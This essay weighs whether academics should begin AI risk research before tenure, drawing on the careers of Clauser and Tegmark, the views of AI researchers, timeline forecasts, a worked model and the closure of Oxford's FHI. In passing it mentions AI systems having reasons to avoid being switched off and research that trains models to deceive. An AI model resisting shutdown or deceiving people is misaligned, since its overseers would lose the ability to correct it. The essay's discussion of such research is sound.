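Clauser looked for a faculty job and did not get one. Freire quotes him as saying that his former supervisor wrote letters warning employers not to hire him to do this kind of experiment because it was "junk science." A letter from August 1972 shows that the head of the physics department at San Jose had asked another physicist whether Clauser's work was real physics. This letter is stronger evidence than Clauser's memories because a colleague wrote it while Clauser was still looking for work. Clauser later moved to other subjects, including nuclear fusion and X-ray imaging. He shared the 2022 Nobel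 Prize with Aspect and Anton Zeilinger.

Besides his choice of topic, Clauser faced a shortage of physics jobs, caused by cuts in public funding, that one historian compared to the 1930s. Freire says it would take a fuller study to establish why particular departments turned him down. Clauser also had strong supporters, one of whom recommended him to the University of California at Santa Cruz as a likely leader among experimentalists, even though Clauser's results threatened the supporter's own theory. When the author David Wick asked some of the physicists who worked on these experiments whether the work had harmed their standing, funding or job prospects, each said no. Freire, who had seen more of the letters, strongly disagrees.

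Memories of hostility may also become harsher with time. Clauser told Ahmed that the famous physicist Richard Feynman had called the experiment silly and thrown him out of his office. In an earlier version of the story that Freire quotes, Feynman was impatient and told Clauser to come back when he had found an error in the theory's predictions. In 1974 Feynman reacted well when two other physicists described a similar experiment to him.

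Freire's history covers several others who took up the subject at about the same time, and they make a better comparison than Clauser and Aspect alone.

| Physicist | Post at the time | Main line of research | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Clauser | Temporary researcher, Berkeley | Tests of Bell's theorem | No faculty job |
| Richard Holt | Doctoral student, Harvard | Precise measurement of atoms | Successful career at the University of Western Ontario |
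| Costas Papaliolios | Not yet tenured, Harvard | Astrophysics | Tenure in 1971 |
| Edward Fry | Assistant professor, Texas A&M | Atomic physics | Published a successful test in 1976 |
| Alain Aspect | Permanent post near Paris | Tests of Bell's theorem | A leader in quantum optics |

Holt, Papaliolios and Fry didn't have tenure either when they became involved, but each also worked on a conventional subject. Papaliolios listed hidden properties among his research topics in reports to Harvard's visiting committees before he got tenure. Clauser had little other work to show departments when he applied for jobs, and he gave talks on Bell's theorem during his search. He later called himself naive for ignoring the stigma. Five people are too few to prove anything, and Harvard was friendlier to the subject than Berkeley, but the pattern fits the advice to work on an unpopular question alongside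 a respectable one.

When Fry first asked the National Science Foundation for money, the reviewers raised no objection to his physics but said the foundation should not waste funds on fruitless pursuits. He then applied elsewhere, with a letter from a Nobel laureate, and presented the same test as one of several uses for a new measuring technique. An AI researcher could similarly describe a study of whether models resist being switched off as a study of how reliably they follow instructions.

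However, a sideline is easy to abandon. Holt and his supervisor, who had the safest careers of the researchers involved, got a result that contradicted quantum mechanics. It could have been an error or one of the most important discoveries of the century. They suspected an error, never published the result in a journal, and did not repeat the experiment. In a 1972 grant proposal, the supervisor had listed finishing it sixth among seven goals. Clauser, who cared much more about the question, repeated the experiment himself and found that quantum mechanics was right.

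### Max Tegmark's double career

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist known for the hypothesis that the physical world is itself a mathematical structure, deliberately kept quiet about his work on an unpopular idea. In Discover's *Everything in the Universe Is Made of Math*, he compares himself to Jekyll and Hyde. When people in authority asked about his research, he told them about mainstream cosmology, and he pursued the larger questions when nobody was watching.

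Max Tegmark told an interviewer for Discover's *Is the Universe Actually Made of Math?* that he put forward his mainstream work whenever he applied for a job. He thought he would have ended up at McDonald's if he had worked only on the big questions. It took him four attempts to publish an early version of his mathematical universe hypothesis, and an older colleague then warned him that his "crackpot ideas" could damage his reputation.

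The warning turned out to be wrong. The University of Pennsylvania gave Tegmark tenure in 2003, and he moved to MIT the next year, according to *Max Tegmark*, a biography from the Singapore AI conference SCAI. He says the strategy worked better than he had expected, and that as an MIT professor he has a moral obligation to younger scientists to be open about this side of his work.

Tegmark's secrecy was only partial. He published the hypothesis under his own name, and at least one senior colleague read it, but he controlled the impression he gave to people deciding whether to hire him. Breaking Carroll's rule against dabbling seems not to have harmed him, perhaps because his main record was so strong. He has written more than 200 technical papers, and he won several competitive awards in the years around his tenure decision. Someone with an average record might not fare as well, and people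 whose double careers failed have less reason to write about them in magazines.

His sideline was also cheap, because a physicist can work on the nature of reality in the evenings without a laboratory, students or a grant. A philosopher or theorist of AI risk could do the same. But an assistant professor who wants to train models to deceive and then test ways of catching them needs computing power and probably a doctoral student, whose thesis will be public.

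### Whether universities punish AI risk research

These precedents matter only if AI risk research carries a penalty like the one Clauser seems to have suffered. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Université de Montréal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, the subject was taboo and "researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it." He said he was already worried about extinction when he went to study under Bengio and hoped that experts would have good reasons not to be, but he found that hardly anyone was thinking about it.

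Bengio has said that many colleagues kept their worries quiet for fear of being judged, and he discussed taboos among AI researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio*. Both men now campaign on AI risk, so they have some reason to emphasize how hard it was to speak. But both worked in the field at the time, and Bengio's remarks reflect poorly on his own profession.

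Their testimony is better evidence that researchers feared punishment than that anyone was punished. Krueger did not name anyone who had been refused a university job or tenure because of the subject. He also said he had talked about extinction at every opportunity for over a decade, and he still became a professor.

The fear may still have been justified. If a taboo is strong enough, few people break it, so few are punished. Penalties are also hard to see from outside, because reviewers write in confidence. Historians can document the doubts about Clauser because he and his correspondents kept their letters and gave long interviews decades later. AI researchers who lost jobs in 2015 may not know why. But the case for complete delay depends on a penalty of 10 or 20 percentage points, and we can't tell from accounts of a general atmosphere whether the penalty is that large or only two points.

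The advice to wait may also have helped create the atmosphere. If every worried researcher waits for tenure before speaking, each of them sees a field where nobody seems worried. Krueger believes the silence set back public discussion by years. He also believes superintelligent AI may be about five years away unless governments act, which is less time than most tenure tracks take.

Krueger says the taboo weakened in 2023. That year he initiated a public statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other AI researchers signed it. An assistant professor who mentions extinction today can cite some of the most respected people in the field, which Krueger could not do as a student.

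### What AI researchers think now

One large survey seems at first to suggest the opposite. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and 3.4 percent of them, or about 126, named existential risk. Another 4.0 percent concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will pursue the aims people give them and stay under human direction. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a late 2025 article by Karanam, who did most of the sorting, presents the result as a correction to media coverage of AI doom. The article does not say how the team chose its sample or what share of the people it approached replied.

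The question measures priorities, so 3.4 percent is not the share of researchers who take the risk seriously. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of causing human extinction might still answer "misuse" because misuse is already happening. The answers also varied widely. The most common, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6 percent, while bias accounted for 4.5 percent and privacy for 4.0 percent. Few people would advise an assistant professor to avoid privacy research because of that figure.

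Researchers give a different picture when surveys ask about the risk directly. In a 2016 survey, 352 researchers who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences considered the effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median estimate was a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, cited these figures in a talk. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, think that some colleagues should study it, and still worry mostly about something else.

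Neither survey asked whether respondents would vote against a tenure candidate for working on the subject, which is what a candidate most needs to know. Carroll says that a candidate needs a few respected supporters and has to avoid respected enemies, but that indifferent colleagues usually go along with whoever knows the field best. Most of the London answers suggest indifference to existential risk, which a candidate can survive. Hostility is more dangerous even when it is rare, and some tenure committees will include people who are hostile to the subject. In the London survey, 5.1 percent of answers named hype as the main worry, more than named existential risk, and one respondent complained of people who treat AI as if they lived in a science fiction film.

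Opposition probably depends a good deal on what kind of AI risk research the candidate does. In early 2022, before ChatGPT, Gates interviewed 86 researchers and asked them about two claims. Many agreed that very capable systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous, partly because they saw the same problem in existing systems. They were much less willing to accept that such systems would have reasons to avoid being switched off, since a system can't achieve its goal if it isn't running. About 76 percent had heard of AI safety, but only about 39 percent had heard of AI alignment.

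Attitudes have moved since then, but the order has probably stayed the same. Experiments on whether current models deceive users, or on how to see what happens inside them, overlap with problems other computer scientists already want to solve. In the London survey, 4.0 percent of respondents named poor performance as their main worry, and 3.8 percent named the opacity of models. A candidate can publish this work in ordinary venues, and reviewers who don't believe in extinction risk from AI can still judge it, so there is little reason to put it off until after tenure.

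Arguments about how a future system might take control are harder to defend before a committee because they offer less of the technical evidence that Carroll says departments trust. Public predictions of extinction within a few years and calls to stop AI development are riskiest, because they attract the press attention he warns about and imply that colleagues' own research may be helping to cause a disaster. An assistant professor in an unsympathetic department has some reason to delay those statements, even if the experiments behind them can go ahead.

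## The case for starting before tenure

Critics of the advice to wait for tenure usually argue first that waiting takes too long. A computer scientist who joins the tenure track in autumn 2027 can expect a decision in about 2033, and would then need a year or two to change subject and train students in it. If companies build dangerously capable AI before then, a method for controlling it that appears in 2035 will come too late. One commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on an effective altruism forum, wrote that universities might take 100 years to work out how to make AI systems pursue the right aims, "but we need it in 10."

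### Six years of probation and current AI timelines

AI timelines estimate when AI will reach a stated level, and forecasters choose very different levels. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives dates for "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence), by which he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he put the chance of reaching it by then at 50 percent. He expected full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, his estimate would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, before or around the computer scientist's tenure vote. This is one person's judgment, and DeepMind is trying to build AGI.

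METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do now by giving them tasks, mostly in software, and estimating how long each would take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that pace, the horizon would pass a working year, about 2,000 hours, in less than two years. By 2033 it would have doubled more than 20 times, to thousands of years of human work, so the trend can't be taken literally over a whole probationary period.

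The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

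A bigger uncertainty is how far the trend applies to real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that for tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time, estimates derived from METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the trend predicts. In METR's own tests, AI models designed no evaluations that its staff considered useful and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A philosopher of AI risk may therefore have longer than an engineer before AI can do the same work.

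For technical researchers, the most relevant forecast is for the "superhuman AI researcher," roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, the most bullish of them had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. If they are right, even someone who starts AI risk research on the first day of a tenure-track job in 2027 has very little time.

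A large panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 percent by their 25 percent gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, six years after the computer scientist's tenure vote.

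Some of the gap comes from the panel's definition of AGI, because a single hard-to-automate occupation could keep AI from meeting it for years after AI had become dangerous. The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also been too cautious. In the panel's own survey, for example, the median expert expected models to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey had closed. Eighteen months is a short test, though, and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, concludes that no group's forecasts seem especially reliable.

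None of these forecasts predicts when AI risk research will stop mattering. That could happen because a catastrophe has occurred, somebody has solved the problem, or AI systems do the research better than people. It could also happen earlier, once companies and governments have made decisions that later findings can't change. But a trusted professor might be most useful in the year after minimal AGI appears, when governments have to decide how to respond. Someone who mainly wants to advise governments can therefore accept Legg's dates and still have a reason to want tenure.

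### What waiting costs even if AI is slow

Many people who wait for tenure never get it. At the University of Michigan, about a quarter of the more recent hires still didn't have it after ten years. Anyone in that group who had put off AI risk research gave up the early years and got no protection. A doctoral student who plans to wait takes a much bigger risk, because they must first get a tenure-track job. One bioengineer, who had known graduate students and postdocs in leading Harvard and MIT laboratories for years, guessed that for every person who got a faculty post, about five others were at least as talented.

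Tenure may be easier to get in computer science. A researcher who replied to the bioengineer guessed that top departments give tenure to about 80 percent of their assistant professors, and that getting hired is the hard part. On that view, an assistant professor can spend some time on a topic that colleagues don't much like without much risk to tenure, though not on one that nobody in the department or elsewhere cares about. There is then less reason to wait for tenure before starting.

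Six years of probation may also change what a researcher wants to do. By the time of the vote, an assistant professor has grants, half-finished theses to supervise and a reputation in one specialty, all reasons to carry on for another year. After a decade of praise for a certain kind of paper, they may also come to believe that those are the papers that matter. The bioengineer admitted that their most successful publication had sped up biotechnology in general, although they cared about making it safer, and that they still didn't know whether it had been the right project.

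A lack of skill is probably a smaller obstacle. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* notes that exceptionally talented people have moved into the field from other quantitative subjects, sometimes in less than a year. But a professor who could change subject in a year may still not want to. The researcher who defended computer science had seen few people in that field change direction after tenure, and thought that professors mostly worked on whatever was in fashion when they were graduate students. If that is right, the doctorate is a better time to take up AI risk than the tenure vote.

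Finally, researchers who wait for tenure lose a chance to influence the field while it is young. 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 300 people were doing technical research on existential risks from AI in 2022. In a field that small, one researcher can define a problem that others work on for years, or build the test they all use. Researchers who start early and get tenure can also write the outside letters that later candidates need and sit on the committees that consider hiring them. If everyone waits, a candidate in 2033 will face the same shortage of senior experts as a candidate today.

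This argument has weakened since 2022, at least for popular technical topics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with research mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told the magazine that safety had become a "super, super hot topic." Someone who joins a crowded line of experiments now will shape it much less than someone who joined in 2018, although less popular questions may still have room for pioneers.

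### Skipping the tenure track

People who think AI will arrive soon often argue that a researcher in a hurry should avoid the tenure track altogether. AI companies, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and nonprofits all employ people to work on AI risk from their first day, with no tenure vote six years later. Companies also have computing power that no computer science department can match. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

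Academic publishing is slow as well. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers a very long time at the frontier of AI. The commenter who wanted a solution within ten years worried instead that the need to publish leads academics to pick small problems they can solve with today's systems. The post's author replied that publishing forces researchers to state a problem precisely and gives them feedback. Researchers can probably do experimental work under this pressure, but it does more harm to theory about future systems, where the first useful result may take longer than a probationary period.

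Researchers who join a company give up some freedom. The computer scientist David Bau (2025) argues that when competition intensifies, companies protect their money and hardware and sacrifice their researchers' freedom if they have to. Students leaving for industry often told him that Google was different, or that OpenAI was a nonprofit. Transformer reports that around 2022, companies including DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being well insulated from commercial pressure but suspects that this would be harder now.

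Company researchers therefore lack the protection that tenure gives to public warnings, and their employer may no longer want a slow project. Nonprofits have no product to defend, but they need donors, and in this field a few donors provide much of the money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on the effects of advanced AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. A nonprofit researcher can ignore the views of computer science professors more easily than those of Coefficient Giving, and has no elected faculty committee to hear the case if the grant ends.

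Another commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* proposed deciding case by case, according to the person and the project, and the post's author agreed. Some projects clearly belong in one place, such as an experiment on the newest unreleased model, which has to be done at the company that owns it. According to 80,000 Hours, most junior jobs in theoretical safety research are probably in universities.

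### Krueger's defense of the university

David Krueger made the best-known case for academia in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021) ("x-risk" means existential risk). He had just accepted a tenure-track post at Cambridge, and many people around him thought industry was a better place for this work. He agreed that companies have more resources, and that someone inside the company that builds AGI might influence how it is built. But he thought universities were better in three ways.

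The first was mentoring. Krueger estimated that an academic can produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry. Less than two years later, he was supervising seven doctoral students, according to the interview *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination* (2023), so his estimate was realistic, at least in numbers. He also expected the growth to compound. If every student became a mentor at the same rate, one academic would grow into a group of 11 after five years and 121 after ten, while one industry researcher would grow into a group of 4 and then 16. But most students won't mentor that many people, and if the first generation began in 2027, the second wouldn't finish until about 2037.

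He also thought a professor has a better platform. A tenure-track post at a leading university carries more status than a company research job, and many academics suspect company employees of being sell-outs. He expected that reducing the risk would probably take radical changes in governance, and that companies would not support changes that threatened their core business. The third advantage was job security, which tenure provides far better than any technology company does.

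Only the third advantage requires tenure. An assistant professor can supervise students and speak with the credibility of a university position from the first day, and Krueger planned to work on AI risk throughout his years before tenure. His essay therefore supports starting before tenure as well as staying in academia.

The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, disagreed with much of the essay. It predicted that the field would grow mainly through good research that gives other people something to work on, since students can get general training in any doctoral program. It also noted that Krueger had not discussed whether early research matters more than later research. If it does, and people work faster in industry, that would favor industry. Industry researchers can also donate more of their salaries. But the newsletter found the argument about the platform the most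 persuasive.

One reader objected that a tenure-track job at a top-20 university is much harder to get than a research job in industry. Another answered that someone could try for the academic job first and, if that failed, move to industry having lost perhaps two years. Krueger had been willing to move anywhere and would have reconsidered academia only if he couldn't get into one of the top 100 or so universities. A reader who worked with language models worried that professors would do little useful research of their own and would matter only through the students they sent to companies. Krueger suggested partnering with industry, lobbying for government money, and using small-scale problems, about which he was more optimistic than most people. This reader's worry has become more serious since 2021, because leading models now cost far more to train.

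Krueger considered timelines one of the main cruxes. He wrote that academia "starts to look like a clear win within 5-10 years," so only someone very confident in shorter timelines should prefer industry. He confirmed that this range was for someone starting a tenure-track job immediately, and said it was more like 10 to 15 years for someone starting a doctorate. Counting from 2027, that gives 2032 to 2037 for a new assistant professor and 2037 to 2042 for a new doctoral student. Both ranges are well before the Forecasting Research Institute panel's medians. Most of the first range and all of the second are after the dates Legg's estimates suggest.

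80,000 Hours puts less weight on timelines, arguing that how well a doctorate suits someone usually matters more than when advanced AI arrives. It also argues that a doctorate isn't pure delay, because students can do useful research and would spend their first years learning anywhere. When it wrote this, it thought transformative AI was plausible by the end of the 2030s, and the argument is harder to accept for someone who expects it in 2027. But the same reasoning applies to the tenure track, where six years as an assistant professor delay work on AI risk only for someone who spends them on another subject.

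### How steeply to discount later work

Krueger gave another reason to plan for longer timelines. He was pessimistic about success if AGI came very soon, and thought people would have more leverage if it took at least a decade. A researcher who agrees should prepare for the futures where preparation can help, even if other futures are more likely.

When Krueger returned to the subject in 2022, one reader argued that this reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. If the field keeps growing, far more people will have worked on the problem by the time AI arrives in 20 years than if it arrives in 5. The reader put the difference at almost a thousandfold, so one extra researcher would matter much less in the slower case. Allowing for the problem becoming somewhat easier to work on, they guessed that work loses value by a factor of about ten for each decade of delay. Another reader had independently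 reached the same objection but would have guessed a factor of three to five.

If work loses value by a factor of ten per decade, it loses about 21 percent for each year of delay. Factors of three to five mean about 10 to 15 percent a year. The bioengineer, who was otherwise much more hostile to academic careers, would have traded two hours of work 15 years from now for one hour today, which implies a loss of less than 5 percent a year. These are guesses by thoughtful people, with no data behind them. The thousandfold figure also requires the field to grow by more than 50 percent a year for 15 years.

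The right discount also depends on the kind of work. A technical result loses value if a hundred other people would soon have found it. The value of training researchers or building an institution can grow with time, and the reader who proposed the factor of ten accepted that very effective work of this kind might outweigh the discount. Krueger expected most of his influence to come through other people, so he had more reason than most to be patient.

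### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. It is illustrative, and every number in it is an assumption. Two researchers begin six years of probation, followed by 24 more years of work. One starts AI risk research at once, and the other plans to take it up after the tenure decision. A year of untenured work on AI risk now counts as 1. The other inputs are:

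- **h**, the chance each year that the work stops mattering.
- **p₀** and **p₁**, the chances of getting tenure for the researcher who starts at once and the one who waits.
- **m**, the value of a year's work with tenure.
- **s**, the value of a year's work after a university has refused tenure.
- **q**, the chance that the researcher who waits really does turn to AI risk later.

The work still matters in year t with probability (1 − h)^(t−1). Let A be the sum of these probabilities over years 1 to 6, and B the sum over years 7 to 30. The two plans are then worth

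Start now: A + B[p₀m + (1 − p₀)s]

Wait: qB[p₁m + (1 − p₁)s].

Suppose that starting at once cuts the chance of tenure from 70 to 30 percent, so p₁ = 0.7 and p₀ = 0.3. Let s = 0.3, m = 4 (a tenured year is worth four untenured ones) and q = 0.8 (one in five of those who wait never make the change). The last column of the table shows the results if starting at once lowers the chance only to 60 percent.

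| Yearly chance the work stops mattering (h) | Chance it still matters after six years | Wait | Start now, p₀ = 0.3 | Start now, p₀ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 83% | 33.3 | 25.9 | 41.9 |
| 10% | 53% | 11.3 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| 30% | 12% | 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

With a large penalty, the answer depends on timelines. Waiting is clearly better if the annual risk that the work stops mattering is 3 percent, the two plans nearly tie at 10 percent, and starting wins by almost four to one at 30 percent. The break-even point is about 9.5 percent. At a constant 3 percent, the work has a 50 percent chance of still mattering after about 23 years, which is close to the panel's median for AGI. At 30 percent, that period is about two years, which is closer to Legg's estimate for minimal AGI. Both comparisons assume that the work stops mattering when the forecaster's kind of AI arrives, but it could stop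 earlier or later.

With p₀ at 0.6, starting at once is better than waiting at any value of h. If the work still matters, each later year has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 2.52 for the researcher who starts at once and 0.8 × (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 2.31 for the one who waits, so starting is ahead even before counting the first six years. Waiting is better only if starting at once lowers the chance of tenure much more, by over 26 percentage points at h = 3 percent and by over about 41 at h = 10 percent. When h is above roughly 17 percent a year, starting at once is better even if it rules out tenure completely.

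The result also depends heavily on q. If everyone who waits later turns to AI risk, the penalty needed to justify waiting at h = 3 percent falls from 26 points to about 10. If fewer than about 62 percent do, starting before tenure is better at h = 3 percent even with the large penalty. People who plan to wait may find q the hardest input to estimate honestly, since they have to predict what they will want after six years of being rewarded for other work.

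The result also depends on how much a tenured year is worth. If it is worth only two untenured years, the plans tie at about 17.2 each when h is 3 percent. Tenured professors still have to teach and sit on committees, so valuing a tenured year at four untenured ones may be too high. The right figure is probably higher for someone who wants to criticize powerful companies in public than for someone who runs experiments that any department would welcome.

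Long timelines alone are not enough to justify waiting, because any discount for later work comes on top of h. Suppose a researcher accepts the panel's long timelines and sets h at 3 percent, but also thinks work loses two-thirds of its value with each decade of delay. The combined loss is about 13 percent a year, which is past the break-even point, so this researcher should start at once despite the large penalty.

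The same method can include a job outside universities. If such a job is worth n a year for all 30 years, its total is n(A + B). With the large penalty, n has to exceed about 1.3 to beat starting on the tenure track when h is 3 percent, but only about 1.05 when h is 30 percent. Someone who needs a company's computing power could easily be 5 percent more productive there. With the smaller penalty, n has to exceed about 2 when h is 3 percent and 1.18 when h is 30 percent. Short timelines therefore favor skipping the tenure track, because they leave few tenured years.

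Universities publish rough figures for p₁. Nobody has measured p₀ for AI risk research, and the evidence of a penalty comes mostly from people who remember a hostile atmosphere. The yearly risk is also unlikely to be constant. If Lifland and colleagues are right, much of it falls in the next few years, and a researcher who reaches 2033 with the work still relevant may face a lower risk afterward. Someone who waits would then have a better chance of a long tenured career if the early danger passes, but also a greater chance of having missed the years when the work mattered.

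A researcher can find out more about p₀ than about timelines by asking who would write the outside letters and whether colleagues would respect the work even if they don't share the worry behind it. If colleagues would respect it, p₀ is probably close to p₁, and starting before tenure is better on any timeline. The calculation favors waiting mainly for someone whose department would punish the work severely, who expects AI to take decades, and who is confident of still wanting to do the work in six years.

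## The case that tenure protects too little

Tenure secures a professor's salary, but experimental research on AI risk also needs grants, computing power and students. Other people control all three and can withhold them without dismissing the professor. An experimentalist who waits six years for tenure therefore gains protection for only part of what the work requires.

### Grants, computing power and students

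Skeptical peers still review a professor's grant proposals after tenure. Arnold notes that even biomedical researchers report pressure to propose "safe" ideas, because they need grants and publications to get tenure. The pressure continues afterward. If each grant lasts three years, a professor with 30 years left after tenure has to persuade reviewers about ten times. Many American universities also pay professors for only nine months a year and expect grants to cover the summer, so a run of rejections can reduce even a tenured professor's pay.

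The university, which usually receives the grant on the professor's behalf, can also decline the money, take months to process it, or refuse to let the professor hire anyone with it.

A professor who studies the newest commercial models depends on their owners for access and computing power. A company can end access or stop donating computing time, and the professor can't appeal to a faculty committee. Models that anyone can download reduce this dependence, but they don't help answer questions about a system its owner hasn't released.

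Students are even harder to secure, because they have to want to work with the professor. A department decides how many doctoral students to admit and which to support, and the students then choose their supervisors. Bengio had a permanent post when neural networks were out of favor, but he still struggled to persuade his students to work on them.

The students had good reason to hesitate. Suppose a professor runs an unpopular project for 15 years with four doctoral students at a time, each of whom takes five years. Twelve students will look for their first job with a thesis on the topic. If the topic cuts each student's chance of an academic job from 20 to 10 percent, the group can expect 1.2 academic jobs instead of 2.4, while tenure keeps the professor's own job as safe as before. Postdoctoral researchers face more risk, since they may have only two years to publish something that another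 department will value.

A professor can reduce this risk by giving each student a second, more conventional project, or by hiring engineers who don't need academic careers. Students of AI risk also have more job options than neural network students did in the 1990s, because companies and nonprofits now hire people with this training. That helps a student who runs experiments on language models much more than one who writes a theoretical thesis about systems nobody has built.

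### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the best-known university institute for AI risk, closed while it still had money to spend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding from the entrepreneur James Martin. Anders Sandberg, who joined in 2006, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

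In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills, and outside faculty members on the appointment panels wanted candidates whose research other academics would recognize. AI risk became a major subject almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, a bestseller published in 2014.

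In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted FHI £13.3 million, funded by what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic, but most jobs there were on two- or three-year contracts.

In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. Researchers left and the institute couldn't freely replace them, so much of the £13.3 million went unspent. By June 2022 the staff had shrunk to its 2017 size, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

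The rules also stopped particular projects. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a forecasting project during the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it worldwide. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter on the institute, Kulveit says universities process grants too slowly for a crisis. He came to fear the same problem with other risks FHI studied.

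### Why Oxford closed it

Oxford has said little about its reasons. In a statement to Ough, the university said it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and decided to close the institute after doing so. It also recognized FHI's contribution and said it expects researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational bandwidth to manage the institute.

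In the closing statement on its website, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blames "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed that the freezes were meant to throttle their work. Sandberg reports that after the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account.

The institute also made enemies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former staff member, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did it serious harm. Staff traveled without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to keep paying for a guest's SIM card because FHI forgot to cancel it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its program for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In comments quoted in the forum post *FHI (Future of Humanity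 Institute) has shut down*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole. He concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics.

In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him and investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. He says he asked whether the email had contributed to the closure and the university said no. The email can't explain the freeze, which began more than two years before it surfaced, but it can't have made FHI easier to defend.

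The conflict between Oxford and FHI seems to have been mostly about how the institute worked. Neither side says that Oxford objected to its conclusions about AI. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI's neighbor, the Global Priorities Institute, studied similar questions and published steadily in philosophy and economics journals. This more conventional approach may have helped it, but it closed too, at the end of July 2025, perhaps for different reasons.

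### Whether permanent posts would have saved the work

Permanent posts would have slowed FHI's decline. When everyone is on a two- or three-year contract, a hiring freeze can nearly empty a group in about three years without anyone being dismissed. With permanent staff, the faculty would have had to either wait for people to leave or justify making them redundant.

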